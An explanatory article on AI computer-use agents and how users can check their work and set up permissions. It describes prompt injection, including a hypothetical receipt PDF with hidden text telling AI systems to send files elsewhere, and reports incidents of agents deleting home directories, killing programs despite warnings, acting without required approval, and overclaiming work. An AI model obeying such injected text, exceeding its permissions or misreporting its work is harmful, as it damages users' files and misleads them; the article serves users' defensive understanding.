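# AI agents that work on a user's computer: how they carry out tasks, what their displayed reasoning shows, and how to check the results

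## What a computer-use agent is and what records it leaves

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer to complete a task for a user. It runs commands, calls other programs, or clicks and types on the screen, and it opens, edits, moves and creates files. A user might ask it to prepare an expense report from a folder of receipts or sort a cluttered Downloads folder. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer such an agent for ordinary office work.

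Chatbots and agents are both built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. A chatbot shows the model's output to the user and stops there. In an agent, other software reads the output, carries out the action it describes, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next action. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the agent returns to the user.

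An agent differs from a standard chatbot in what happens after the prompt. Google's product page *Meet Tasks in Gemini* instead says that chatbots wait for a prompt while an agent can act proactively. That seems slightly off, since most jobs for Google's own agent also begin with a typed prompt. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance* lists the steps that follow the prompt for a Google model that operates browsers. The software sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. The model replies, typically with a "function call" that stands for one action, such as a click or some typing. Client-side code executes that action, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

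Such a request is a tool call, the general name for any single request by the model to do something outside itself, such as read a file, run a script or click a button. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes an example OpenAI gave when it introduced an earlier agent in 2025, in which the model downloads a file from the web, runs a command on it, then views the output in a browser. That takes at least three tool calls, and each after the first depends on what the previous one returned. The model only writes the requests. The surrounding software carries them out, so the model never accesses the disk directly, and this matters a good deal for which records a user can trust.

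It also means that an agent's mistake may already have changed files on the disk by the time anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

### The products in late 2026

Anthropic launched Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for Max subscribers on macOS. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, a user gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to one folder, and Claude planned the job and read, edited and created files there while posting updates. Cowork is now available on every paid plan, and most of the work now happens off the user's machine. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that code runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and that Claude reaches local files through the desktop app, which has to stay open for as long as the task needs them. For big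 jobs, Cowork uses subagents, which are additional copies of the model that each do part of the task and report back.

OpenAI followed on July 9, 2026, with ChatGPT Work. On a desktop, it can use local files and apps, and its Computer Use feature clicks, types and moves files in the background, according to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The product now runs on GPT-6, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* lists it for all plans on macOS and Windows. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells users to keep the "Work locally" setting on when a task needs apps or files on their computer. Even with this setting on, OpenAI may store the task's messages and context in the cloud.

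Google uses two names, Gemini Spark and Tasks in Gemini, for what looks like one feature. *Gemini Spark updates* introduced Gemini Spark for the Mac, with examples such as sorting all the PDFs in a Downloads folder and building a budget spreadsheet from invoices saved on the computer. *Download Gemini for desktop* describes much the same folder clean-up as part of Tasks in Gemini, which is available only on macOS for now, with more features to come on Windows. Tasks in Gemini is free for adults in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan, though the features vary by region and platform. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced on November 19, 2026, that the Mac app can also navigate apps and websites for the user.

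Unlike Anthropic's product of the same name, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork cannot open files stored on the user's own device, as of August 2026 (Microsoft, *Get started with Cowork*). It creates and edits documents, sends email and manages files, but only in OneDrive and other connected cloud services. Someone whose documents are all in OneDrive may never notice this limit, but it will affect someone who keeps tax papers in a folder on the desktop. Copilot Cowork became generally available to business customers on June 16, 2026 (Microsoft, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026), and a version for personal accounts is still in preview. Microsoft has been developing access to local files separately. Its *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a test version of Copilot Actions, an agent that works directly on local files inside a contained workspace. A year later, at its Ignite conference,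 Microsoft (2026) promised that Copilot on Windows can "complete local actions", but gave no details and did not mention Copilot Actions.

Two of these four products grew out of coding agents. Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. OpenAI built ChatGPT Work on the technology of Codex, its coding agent, which more than a million people were already using for work outside software. Most of the good research is on coding agents, and this shared technology makes it relevant to office work. But success in coding is weaker evidence of reliability in office work than the makers suggest. Anthropic told Axios that software engineers rely on Claude Code for production work and would not trust it if its output needed constant cleaning up. That may well be true, but engineers also have automated tests that fail when the code is wrong, and office tasks such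 as processing receipts generally have no equivalent.

### What is left to look at when the job is over

In one of Microsoft's customer stories, a team used Copilot Cowork to compare nearly four thousand files across two versions of a product. Nobody is going to repeat that comparison by hand to check the agent's work. People who delegate work on this scale depend on the four things the agent leaves behind.

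| Record | What it is | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed reasoning | Whatever the product shows the user as the agent's thinking | The model, sometimes with a second model that condenses the text |
| Action log | The record of every tool call and what each one returned; research papers also call it a transcript or trajectory | The software around the model |
| Final report | The message in which the agent tells the user what it did and found | The model |
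| End state | The files, folders and accounts as they are after the agent has stopped | The file system or online service, which stores whatever the tool calls produced |

Many models write text for themselves before they act or answer, which researchers call the raw reasoning, or chain of thought. The reasoning that a product displays is often only a summary of this longer text. A model writes the words in either case, and it can make false statements about its own work as easily as about anything else. The final report can also be false. When the model writes it, much of the action log is normally part of its input, so it has the information for an accurate report, but nothing in the basic loop forces the report to match the log.

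The software writes the action log as it carries out the tool calls, ordinarily without the model's involvement. If the log shows that the agent opened a certain file at 10:42, then it almost certainly did. The log reliably records which calls ran and what they returned, but the returned output can itself be wrong. For example, the model might write a script that prints "40 receipts processed" at the end, whatever happened before. The log will contain that line, and a hurried reader could take it as evidence that the script processed forty receipts.

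A more common problem is that the user never sees the whole log. Copilot Cowork shows step-by-step updates such as "Composing your email" or "Creating your presentation", which label stretches of work but omit the individual calls. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes a work panel with two lists, "Progress" and "Files". They look alike but deserve different amounts of trust. "Progress" contains completed, current and planned steps, so it must be at least partly a plan, with ticks added as the work proceeds. "Files" contains the files that the agent read or updated, each of which the user can click to open, and is much closer to an extract from a log.

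Fuller records exist, but they tend to go to people other than the user. Microsoft keeps task logs, screenshots and outputs for limited periods for safety and troubleshooting. OpenAI lets administrators of company accounts view ChatGPT Work's conversations and actions through its Compliance API. An employee's IT department may therefore be better able to reconstruct a task than the employee who assigned it.

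The last record is the end state, which is the result of the job rather than an account of it. For example, a person can look in the folder to see whether a spreadsheet named "March expenses" is there. The file system also records the file's size and when it was last changed, and this information comes from the operating system rather than the model. The agent produced the contents, however, so the spreadsheet can exist and still have the wrong total. A person can check that total against the receipts without relying on what the agent said.

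### Three questions that need separate answers

Suppose the folder of receipts mentioned earlier contains forty. The user asks for a spreadsheet with one row per receipt, a category for each and a total at the bottom. The agent works for ten minutes, showing its reasoning as it goes, and finishes with a cheerful message. The user can now ask three questions, and a good answer to one is only weak evidence about the others.

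Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful when it reflects what drove the action. Suppose the agent files a dinner under "client entertainment", and its displayed reasoning gives the size of the bill as the reason. The folder also contains an old note from the user's manager asking for as much as possible to go under client entertainment. If that note tipped the choice and the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning is unfaithful, even though the bill really was large. The finished spreadsheet won't reveal this, because the row looks the same in both cases. The log would only show that the agent opened the note. To test whether the note affected the choice, somebody would have to remove it and rerun the job, probably more than once.

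**Does the final report match the action log?** The agent reported that it had read all forty receipts, but its log shows that it opened only thirty-one. An overclaim is a statement that the agent did work which its own log shows it did not do. This is easier to check than the question about reasoning, because anyone who has the log can count the receipts opened. A user who has only the final message can't tell that nine receipts are missing unless the number of rows reveals it.

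An agent can report its work accurately and still fail to do what the user wanted. Suppose a user wants the expenses from one trip but doesn't specify which, and the folder holds receipts from two. The agent enters all forty receipts and accurately reports doing so. Its records don't show the mistake because they don't include what the user left unsaid. Misunderstandings can also lead to lost files. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Cowork feature brings Claude Code's agent capabilities to people* reported that, when Cowork launched, Anthropic warned that Claude could take destructive actions, such as deleting files, if it misunderstood a request. For example, "Clean up this folder" can mean sorting the old drafts or deleting them. Cowork now has to ask for permission before it permanently deletes a file, but that doesn't prevent errors such as including the wrong trip in a spreadsheet.

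An agent can also produce a correct result and a false report. It might skip nine receipts, copy their amounts from a bank statement in the same folder, and reach the correct total, then report that it read every receipt. Some users would be content with that, but the total was correct only because the bank statement happened to be in the folder. A user who concludes that the agent reads every receipt will be wrong about what it does next month.

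An agent can do more harm when it works on personal files, because they are often unique and private, and few people keep earlier versions of them. A programmer whose agent ruins a file can usually restore yesterday's copy, but a folder of scanned letters or tax papers may exist in only one place. Its owner also may not want its contents to leave the machine.

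## How the agent works through a task on files

Suppose a user has a folder of 250 receipt scans with names like "scan_0147.pdf". Someone scanned ten of the receipts twice, so ten files are duplicates. The user asks the agent to rename every file by date and vendor, move the duplicates into a separate folder, and build an expense spreadsheet with one row per purchase and a total at the bottom. The spreadsheet should have 240 purchase rows. The job is ordinary, and Anthropic suggests both receipt processing and batch renaming as uses for Cowork.

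### The loop on 250 receipts

The agent knows nothing about the folder at first, so its first tool call lists the contents. The software returns 250 file names, none of which indicates a date or vendor. The agent then writes a plan and will probably open a few receipts to see how much they vary.

The agent can read the remaining scans as images, or it can run text-recognition software over the whole folder and work from the text. Images tend to work better for crumpled paper and handwriting, but text takes up much less room in the model's input, and the agent can search it later. The user usually doesn't choose the method and may never learn which one the agent used.

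Once it has a date, vendor and amount for each receipt, the agent writes a script, a short program that renames the files and fills in the spreadsheet. One script replaces 250 separate rename requests. The software runs the script and returns its output. Suppose the output shows 237 rows and ten duplicates. That accounts for 247 of the 250 receipts, so three are missing. The agent finds three scans whose dates the script couldn't interpret and reads the dates from the images. It then corrects the script, runs it again, gets 240 rows and writes the final report.

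The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the software resends the history of the job at every step. This history has to fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text and images the model can take in at once. On a long job the window fills up, and the software has to shorten the history.

| Step | What enters the context window | What a shortened history may lose |
|---|---|---|
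| List the folder | 250 file names | The original names, which the agent can't list again after renaming |
| Plan | The plan, in the model's own words | Conditions from the user's request that the plan left out |
| Read the receipts | An image or some text for each receipt | Everything except the values the agent noted, such as a handwritten tip |
| Write and run the script | The code and whatever it printed | The rule the script used to recognize a duplicate |
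| Inspect the result | Row counts and perhaps the first few rows | Little, but the agent never saw the rows it didn't print |
| Correct | Three more scans and the changed code | Why the first version failed |
| Report | The final message | Nothing further, though the message rests on whatever survived until then |

The context window can fill quickly. If each scan took up 1,500 tokens (the units in which models measure text and images), 250 scans would take up 375,000 tokens before any plan, script or output. A common remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the summary replaces the history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, says that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. If a summary in the receipts job left out that one vendor prints the day before the month, the agent might start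 misdating that vendor's receipts halfway through the folder.

OpenAI addresses this in Codex by letting GPT-6 Astra keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. The feature was experimental at launch. How the software handles memory can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Because these are games, the size of the gap doesn't carry over to receipts, but the gap is evidence that notes alone don't solve the problem.

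Office tasks show the same weakness. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, including a travel reimbursement claim with receipts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence for the claim, but the daily allowance and attachment details were no longer exact when it submitted the form. The lab's explanation is that agents often store the state of a task only in their compressed reasoning. If that's right, an agent could guard against such errors by writing each receipt's values to a file as it reads them, so that it can look them up even if they are lost from its context.

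### Connectors, the browser and the screen

The receipts are ordinary files in a folder, so the agent can handle them with file commands and scripts. It needs another method for online services and desktop programs, for instance if the user also wants the expenses entered into the company's accounting software. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order in which Claude tries these other methods. Claude starts with connectors, which are direct links to services such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack. If no connector exists, it may use a browser. Its last option is to operate the screen.

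Anthropic describes this order as using the most precise tool first, and later says that Claude "typically prioritizes the fastest method". The most precise tool will usually also be the fastest, but "typically" allows exceptions, so a user who cares which method Claude uses should name it in the request.

When the agent works through the screen, it needs a new screenshot for every round of the loop. The model finds a target, such as a button, and requests a click at that position. It then has to use the next screenshot to work out whether the click had the intended effect.

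Renaming one receipt on the screen takes four actions. The agent selects the file, opens its name for editing, types the new name and presses Enter. For 250 receipts, that comes to a thousand actions. XLANG Lab's software paused for three seconds after each action, so the pauses alone would take fifty minutes. A script can rename the same files in about a second. Similarly, Anthropic says that fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while navigating the app on the screen takes much longer.

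The screen route also produces more errors. A file command contains the file's exact name and normally fails with an error message if no such file exists. A click affects whatever is at the clicked position at that moment. If a new file appears at the top of the list after the agent takes its screenshot, every receipt moves down a row and the agent renames the wrong one. An extreme case is a booking task in *OSWorld 2.0* with a promotional pop-up that keeps moving. The agent identified the close button correctly, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

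Some agents save time by sending several actions at once and looking at the screen only afterwards. In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks this way, compared with 18.5% when it took one action at a time, and it needed about 103 turns per task instead of 190. Opus 4.7's completion rate rose more, from 13.9% to 18.2%.

### Where the work runs

Cowork originally ran on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes two environments. The part that handles the conversation and reads and writes files runs directly on the computer, and a permission system limits it to folders the user has connected. Scripts and shell commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated Linux computer that can't access the rest of the user's real computer. If the virtual machine fails to start, Claude can still read and write files but can't run scripts,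 so it might have to rename the receipts one at a time.

A virtual machine protects the rest of the computer much better than it protects the receipts, because the agent needs permission to change the receipts to do the task.

Anthropic states that when Claude controls the screen, no sandbox, or isolated environment, separates it from the user's applications. Claude asks before it uses each app, but one app can open another. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

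In October 2026 Anthropic moved most personal users of Cowork to its cloud. Legouge (2026), in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*, reported that new tasks on the Pro and Max plans would run on Anthropic's servers from October 6. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* confirms this and adds the Ultra plan. Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" setting, and users who had chosen it can't switch back, though tasks they had already started stay on their computers until finished. Anthropic now directs users to Claude Code in the desktop app for new tasks that run only on their machine. Its help page *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still includes instructions for switching off cloud execution, which no longer work on these three plans.

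Anthropic stresses that folders stay on the user's computer and that Claude fetches copies of only the files a task needs. This limits what is copied in many jobs, but the receipts job needs every file in the folder, so copies of all 250 receipts may end up on Anthropic's servers. They remain there until the user deletes the session, after which Anthropic removes them under its retention rules.

If the agent is running in the cloud and the user closes the desktop app halfway through, the session continues but loses access to the folder. The agent could then finish the spreadsheet from the copies it already has but be unable to rename the originals. Working files can also be lost, since Anthropic keeps only what Claude hands over at the end. In this job, these might include the text of each receipt and a list matching old file names to new ones. Both would be useful for checking the work later,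 so it makes sense to ask for them as part of the result.

### What the main agent learns from subagents

The agent can divide a large folder among subagents. According to Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview*, each subagent starts with an empty context and works in parallel with the others. For example, five subagents could take fifty receipts each. Each would have plenty of room in its context for its scans, and the whole job would finish sooner.

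The drawback is that no single copy of the model reads all the receipts. A subagent works from the instructions the main agent wrote for it, and the main agent works from what the subagents send back. If they return a table with the file name, date, vendor and amount of each receipt, the main agent can still compare all 250, but if one returns only "50 receipts processed, no duplicates found", the main agent can't compare those 50 with the rest.

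If the scans are in random order, the other copy of a duplicated scan is equally likely to be any of the remaining 249 files, 200 of which belong to other subagents. So roughly eight of the ten duplicates would be split between two subagents, and neither could notice. Each could truthfully report that its own batch contained no duplicates. The spreadsheet would have about 248 rows and a total that was too high.

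Subagents can also handle the same thing differently. One might write "Shell" as the vendor where another writes "Shell Station 4417", so a search by vendor misses some of the files. The main agent can prevent this by setting a naming rule in advance, but most of the receipts are still unread at that point. The main agent may also repeat a subagent's mistaken claim in the final report.

### How often agents succeed

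The best public evidence on long computer tasks comes from XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0*. Each task has a realistic starting point, with local files, earlier messages and working copies of services such as email and online banking. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In some tasks, a new message arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. Others leave out information the agent needs, so it has to ask a simulated user.

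The lab scored the final state of the files and services in each run against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Programs checked most of them, and a language model judged the rest, which made up 11.5% of the total score. This produced two quite different results: the full-completion rate, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, and the partial score, which is the average share of checkpoint credit the agent earned.

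| Model | Test set | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108 tasks, June 2026 version | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 108 tasks, June 2026 version | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108 tasks, June 2026 version | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August 2026 version | Not in OpenAI's launch post | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August 2026 version | Not in OpenAI's launch post | 70.2% |
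| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August 2026 version | Not in OpenAI's launch post | 65.7% |

At launch, the best agent fully completed about one task in five, at roughly $72 per task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, with a mean partial score below 30%, and only 11% were easy.

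OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score, so comparing it with the 20.6% doesn't show that agents became more than three times as reliable over the summer. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion rate of zero. A partial score can't be converted into a full-completion rate. In the table, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7, yet it finished fewer tasks.

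The 54.8% for Opus 4.8 is the right kind of number to compare with, but it comes from a different set of tasks. OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark, included only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported each model's best score at any effort setting. The fairest comparison is with Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same subset. Agents have very likely improved since June, but it is harder to tell from their makers' figures how many tasks the newer ones finish without a mistake. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a vendor's leaderboard, raised the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that OpenAI hadn't published its full-completion rate and that there were no independent results yet.

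For someone who has to submit an expense claim, full completion is usually the more relevant measure, because one wrong amount in a spreadsheet of 240 rows makes the total wrong. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, which tracks the public leaderboard, also uses full completion for its chart. The measure can be too strict for other tasks, since a folder of 250 files is still useful if one is badly named.

Many scores above 80% come from the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. In June, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* listed GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. Evidently, models that do well on these short tasks can still fail most long ones.

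The newest results come from November 17, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that the model scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, again with partial credit. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents in that benchmark work in real software through both the screen and a command line, and graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers.

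Another figure in the same report may be more useful to people who work with spreadsheets. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, the model would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the model probably gets a large group of them right every time and is unreliable on a smaller group. Users can't easily tell which group a question belongs to.

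None of these tests is much like the receipts job. At a minute per receipt, the job would take a person more than four hours, which would put it among the tasks that no agent completed, but its length comes from repetition, and XLANG Lab deliberately left out tasks that are difficult because they are repetitive. The agent can also use scripts throughout, whereas the benchmark's main official results typically come from agents that rely on screen actions, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which gave its own agent a command line as well.

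Scripts probably wouldn't have prevented most of the failures, though. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 already devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and file operations, and it still completed only 13% of the tasks. The lab concluded that the agents could operate the computer well enough but failed because they lost track of conditions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. An agent working on a folder of receipts can make the same mistakes.

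### Typical errors

Some errors come from misread content. The agent takes the subtotal for the total, or reads a faded 8 as a 3. A date such as 03/04/2026 can mean March 4 or April 3, and both look reasonable in a spreadsheet. Such a misreading usually affects one receipt at a time and produces no error message. Similarly, in an engineering task in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a believable model of a bracket, but its geometry was wrong.

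An agent can also make the right kind of change in the wrong place. In the receipts folder, for example, it could add this year's expenses to last year's spreadsheet. In XLANG Lab's purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 bypassed the spreadsheet program and edited the workbook's underlying code. It was supposed to add the approved purchases as new rows, but it overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. Sometimes an agent causes damage outside the task. When an unexpected prompt got in its way, one agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

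A faulty script is more dangerous because it applies the same mistake to every file. If the task is to rename receipts by date and vendor, two scans of the same receipt get the same new name. Python's basic rename command stops with an error on Windows if that name is taken, but on macOS and Linux it replaces the existing file without warning. If the script renames the files there before it sets the duplicates aside, ten scans are lost. The folder then contains 240 files, which match the 240 rows in the spreadsheet, and the only sign of a problem is the empty duplicates folder. Receipts for two different purchases from the same café on the same day would also get the same name, and the overwritten scan would be the only copy of its receipt. Cowork's permission prompt for permanent deletions may not cover a rename that overwrites a file.

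The agent may also choose one meaning of an ambiguous request without telling the user. "Duplicate" could mean two identical files or two scans of the same piece of paper. A script that looks for identical files will miss the second kind, since no two scans are exactly alike. A script that compares date, vendor and amount will find them, but it will also treat two coffees bought from the same vendor at the same price on the same day as one purchase. If this happens twice, two of the twelve scans the agent sets aside as duplicates are separate purchases. The twelve scans and the 238 rows it enters still add up to 250, so the check that caught the three missing receipts earlier doesn't reveal the mistake. The user never said how many duplicates there were, so the agent has no reason to doubt that there are twelve.

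Agents often fail to ask in such cases. XLANG Lab's benchmark includes an application for a US exchange-visitor form with some financial evidence missing, and the weaker runs submitted it incomplete rather than ask the simulated user. Only six of the 108 tasks test this ability, too few to show much about which model does it better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome, makes sensible assumptions about the rest if the user doesn't reply, and waits for an answer on consequential decisions. But the model still has to recognize that there is a decision to make. The user can remove the decision about duplicates in advance by defining a duplicate as two scans of the same purchase, and can also ask for a list of every pair the agent set aside.

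## Setting up the task: access, permissions and backups

A faulty script can overwrite ten receipts in under a second, so whether the user can recover them depends mostly on choices made before the agent starts. The user chooses a folder, decides whether it holds originals or copies, sets what the agent may change and which actions need approval, arranges a backup, and writes the request. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from programmers. Their agents often run under the programmer's own account and can reach almost everything on the machine, whereas Cowork's file tools can reach only connected folders.

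### The folder, and whether it holds the originals

The strict choice is a folder that contains only the 250 scans. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* suggests a dedicated working folder, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises users to keep financial records, passwords and personal documents out of it. Receipts are financial records, so the user can't follow that advice fully here, but can keep bank statements and tax returns somewhere else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

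If the user connects the whole Documents folder, they don't have to work out in advance which files the agent will need, such as last year's spreadsheet or the company's list of expense categories. But the agent's mistakes can then affect other files too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing files. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and in 42% of those the harm went beyond the project folder. People rarely post about jobs that went well, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm, but they do show that an agent with access outside the project folder can do damage there. For the receipts, copying the category list into the folder gives the agent what it needs.

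The user should decide what access to give before starting, because access can be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to revoke a folder permission inside a Cowork session. New sessions started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it. Anthropic has changed Cowork a good deal since then, so this may no longer be true.

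Copying 250 scans takes little time or disk space, and it protects the original file names as well as the contents. The drawback is that the user has two sets of receipts and has to replace one with the other at the end. That might justify working on the originals with a good backup for a photo library of several hundred gigabytes, but not for 250 receipts.

The user should make the copy by hand and connect only the copy, because leaving this to the agent brings back the risk that the copy was meant to remove. In August 2026, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the model had mistaken a developer's home directory, which holds all of a user's personal files, for a temporary backup and deleted it.

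Zhong and colleagues built a more refined version of the same idea, a Linux file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS is a research system, so most people will have to use a copied folder instead.

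### Read and write access

Anthropic divides Claude's tools into read tools, which open a file or take a screenshot, and write tools, which delete a file, run a command or click on the screen. Connecting a folder in Cowork lets Claude read, change and permanently delete the files in it.

The receipts job doesn't need all of this at once. To build the spreadsheet, the agent only has to read the scans and create one new file. It only needs to change the scans when it renames them or moves duplicates into their folder. A cautious user could therefore split the job into two tasks. In the first, the agent builds the spreadsheet with a column of proposed file names. After the user has looked through the names, the agent applies them in the second task. If the agent is working on copies, there's little reason not to do everything in one run, which is quicker.

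Marking the scans as read-only may not stop a program from deleting them. On macOS and Linux, the right to delete or rename a file normally depends on the folder's permissions, not the file's, so a program that can write to the folder can also delete a read-only scan in it.

Bad writes, such as replacing real content with made-up data, were more common than deletions in the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analyzed (44% versus 39%). The other 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords, which an agent can cause with only read access.

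### Instructions hidden in ordinary documents

Reading a file can also lead the agent to do something the user never asked for. The model receives the user's request and the text of the files through the same input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from the material it is working on. Prompt injection is text in a file or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction and follows. Suppose one of the receipts is a PDF emailed by an unfamiliar vendor. It looks like a normal invoice, but it contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to send the other files to an outside address. The user can't see this text, but text-extraction software may pick it up along with the prices.

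According to Anthropic, an attack is possible only if Claude can both read content from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could harm the user. The receipts job always meets the first condition, because vendors wrote the receipts. The user has more control over the second. The job doesn't need email or other online services, so the user can disconnect them without affecting it. An injected instruction could still make the agent falsify the spreadsheet or damage the scans, but the agent would have fewer ways to send anything out. If the finished claim needs to go to the accounts department, the user can email it personally. Restricting Cowork's network access isn't enough by itself, because Anthropic notes that the restriction doesn't cover connectors or the tools for searching the web and fetching pages.

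Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often such attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document published with the model. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

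Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card's figures for other models in the Gray Swan test. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries, so the actual figure of 20.0% suggests that some scenarios are much easier to exploit than others. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own document, which is a reason for some caution about its competitors' results.

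The rates measure how often attacks succeed once a hostile instruction has reached the model, not how many receipts contain one. For most people that number is probably close to zero, but an attacker can send the same invoice to a hundred thousand people, and then even a success rate well below 1% produces victims. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the figures describe an earlier model.

How often injection attacks succeed depends heavily on how the agent works. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and even with safeguards 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. These numbers are old, but they are another reason to limit the receipts job to file tools. VentureBeat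 also found that, by mid-2026, OpenAI had published an injection test only for connectors and Google had published none.

Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The user should therefore still assume that an attack could get through, and limit what it could do.

### Which actions need approval

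Cowork has three approval settings. With "Manually approve", Claude stops and asks the user. With "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action before it runs and blocks those it judges unsafe. However, it skips this review for connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. With "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions.

Both Anthropic and Dartmouth recommend manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo. The objection is that a long job can produce more approval requests than anyone will read. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without approving each action. Michael and Roesner criticize commercial agents for offering few options between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that the user can barely inspect or control. They also found that a setting's name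 can mislead. When they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and later said it had inferred permission from their request.

An approval prompt also tends to show the command rather than its effect. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which a subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol used the wrong location for the home directory in a deletion command and deleted the user's real home directory. Requiring approval for that exact command wouldn't have shown the user which files it was about to delete. In the receipts job, the agent might ask for permission to run "rename_receipts.py", which looks harmless whether or not the script overwrites ten scans.

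Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, says that "Deleting anything needs your approval." The safety page promises only that Cowork asks before *permanently* deleting files, and adds that this protection doesn't cover computer use, Anthropic's name for Claude operating the screen. It is also unclear whether the prompt still appears under "Skip all approvals", since the same page says that nothing checks Claude's actions in that mode.

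Anthropic's two safety pages differ on screen control too:

| Topic | *Use Claude Cowork safely* | The page on computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on actions | Claude acts on the screen without the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools | An "action review" scans for signs of prompt injection |
| Applications | Claude asks before it uses each application; the user should block sensitive ones | The same, plus a default block on some sensitive applications, such as trading and cryptocurrency platforms |
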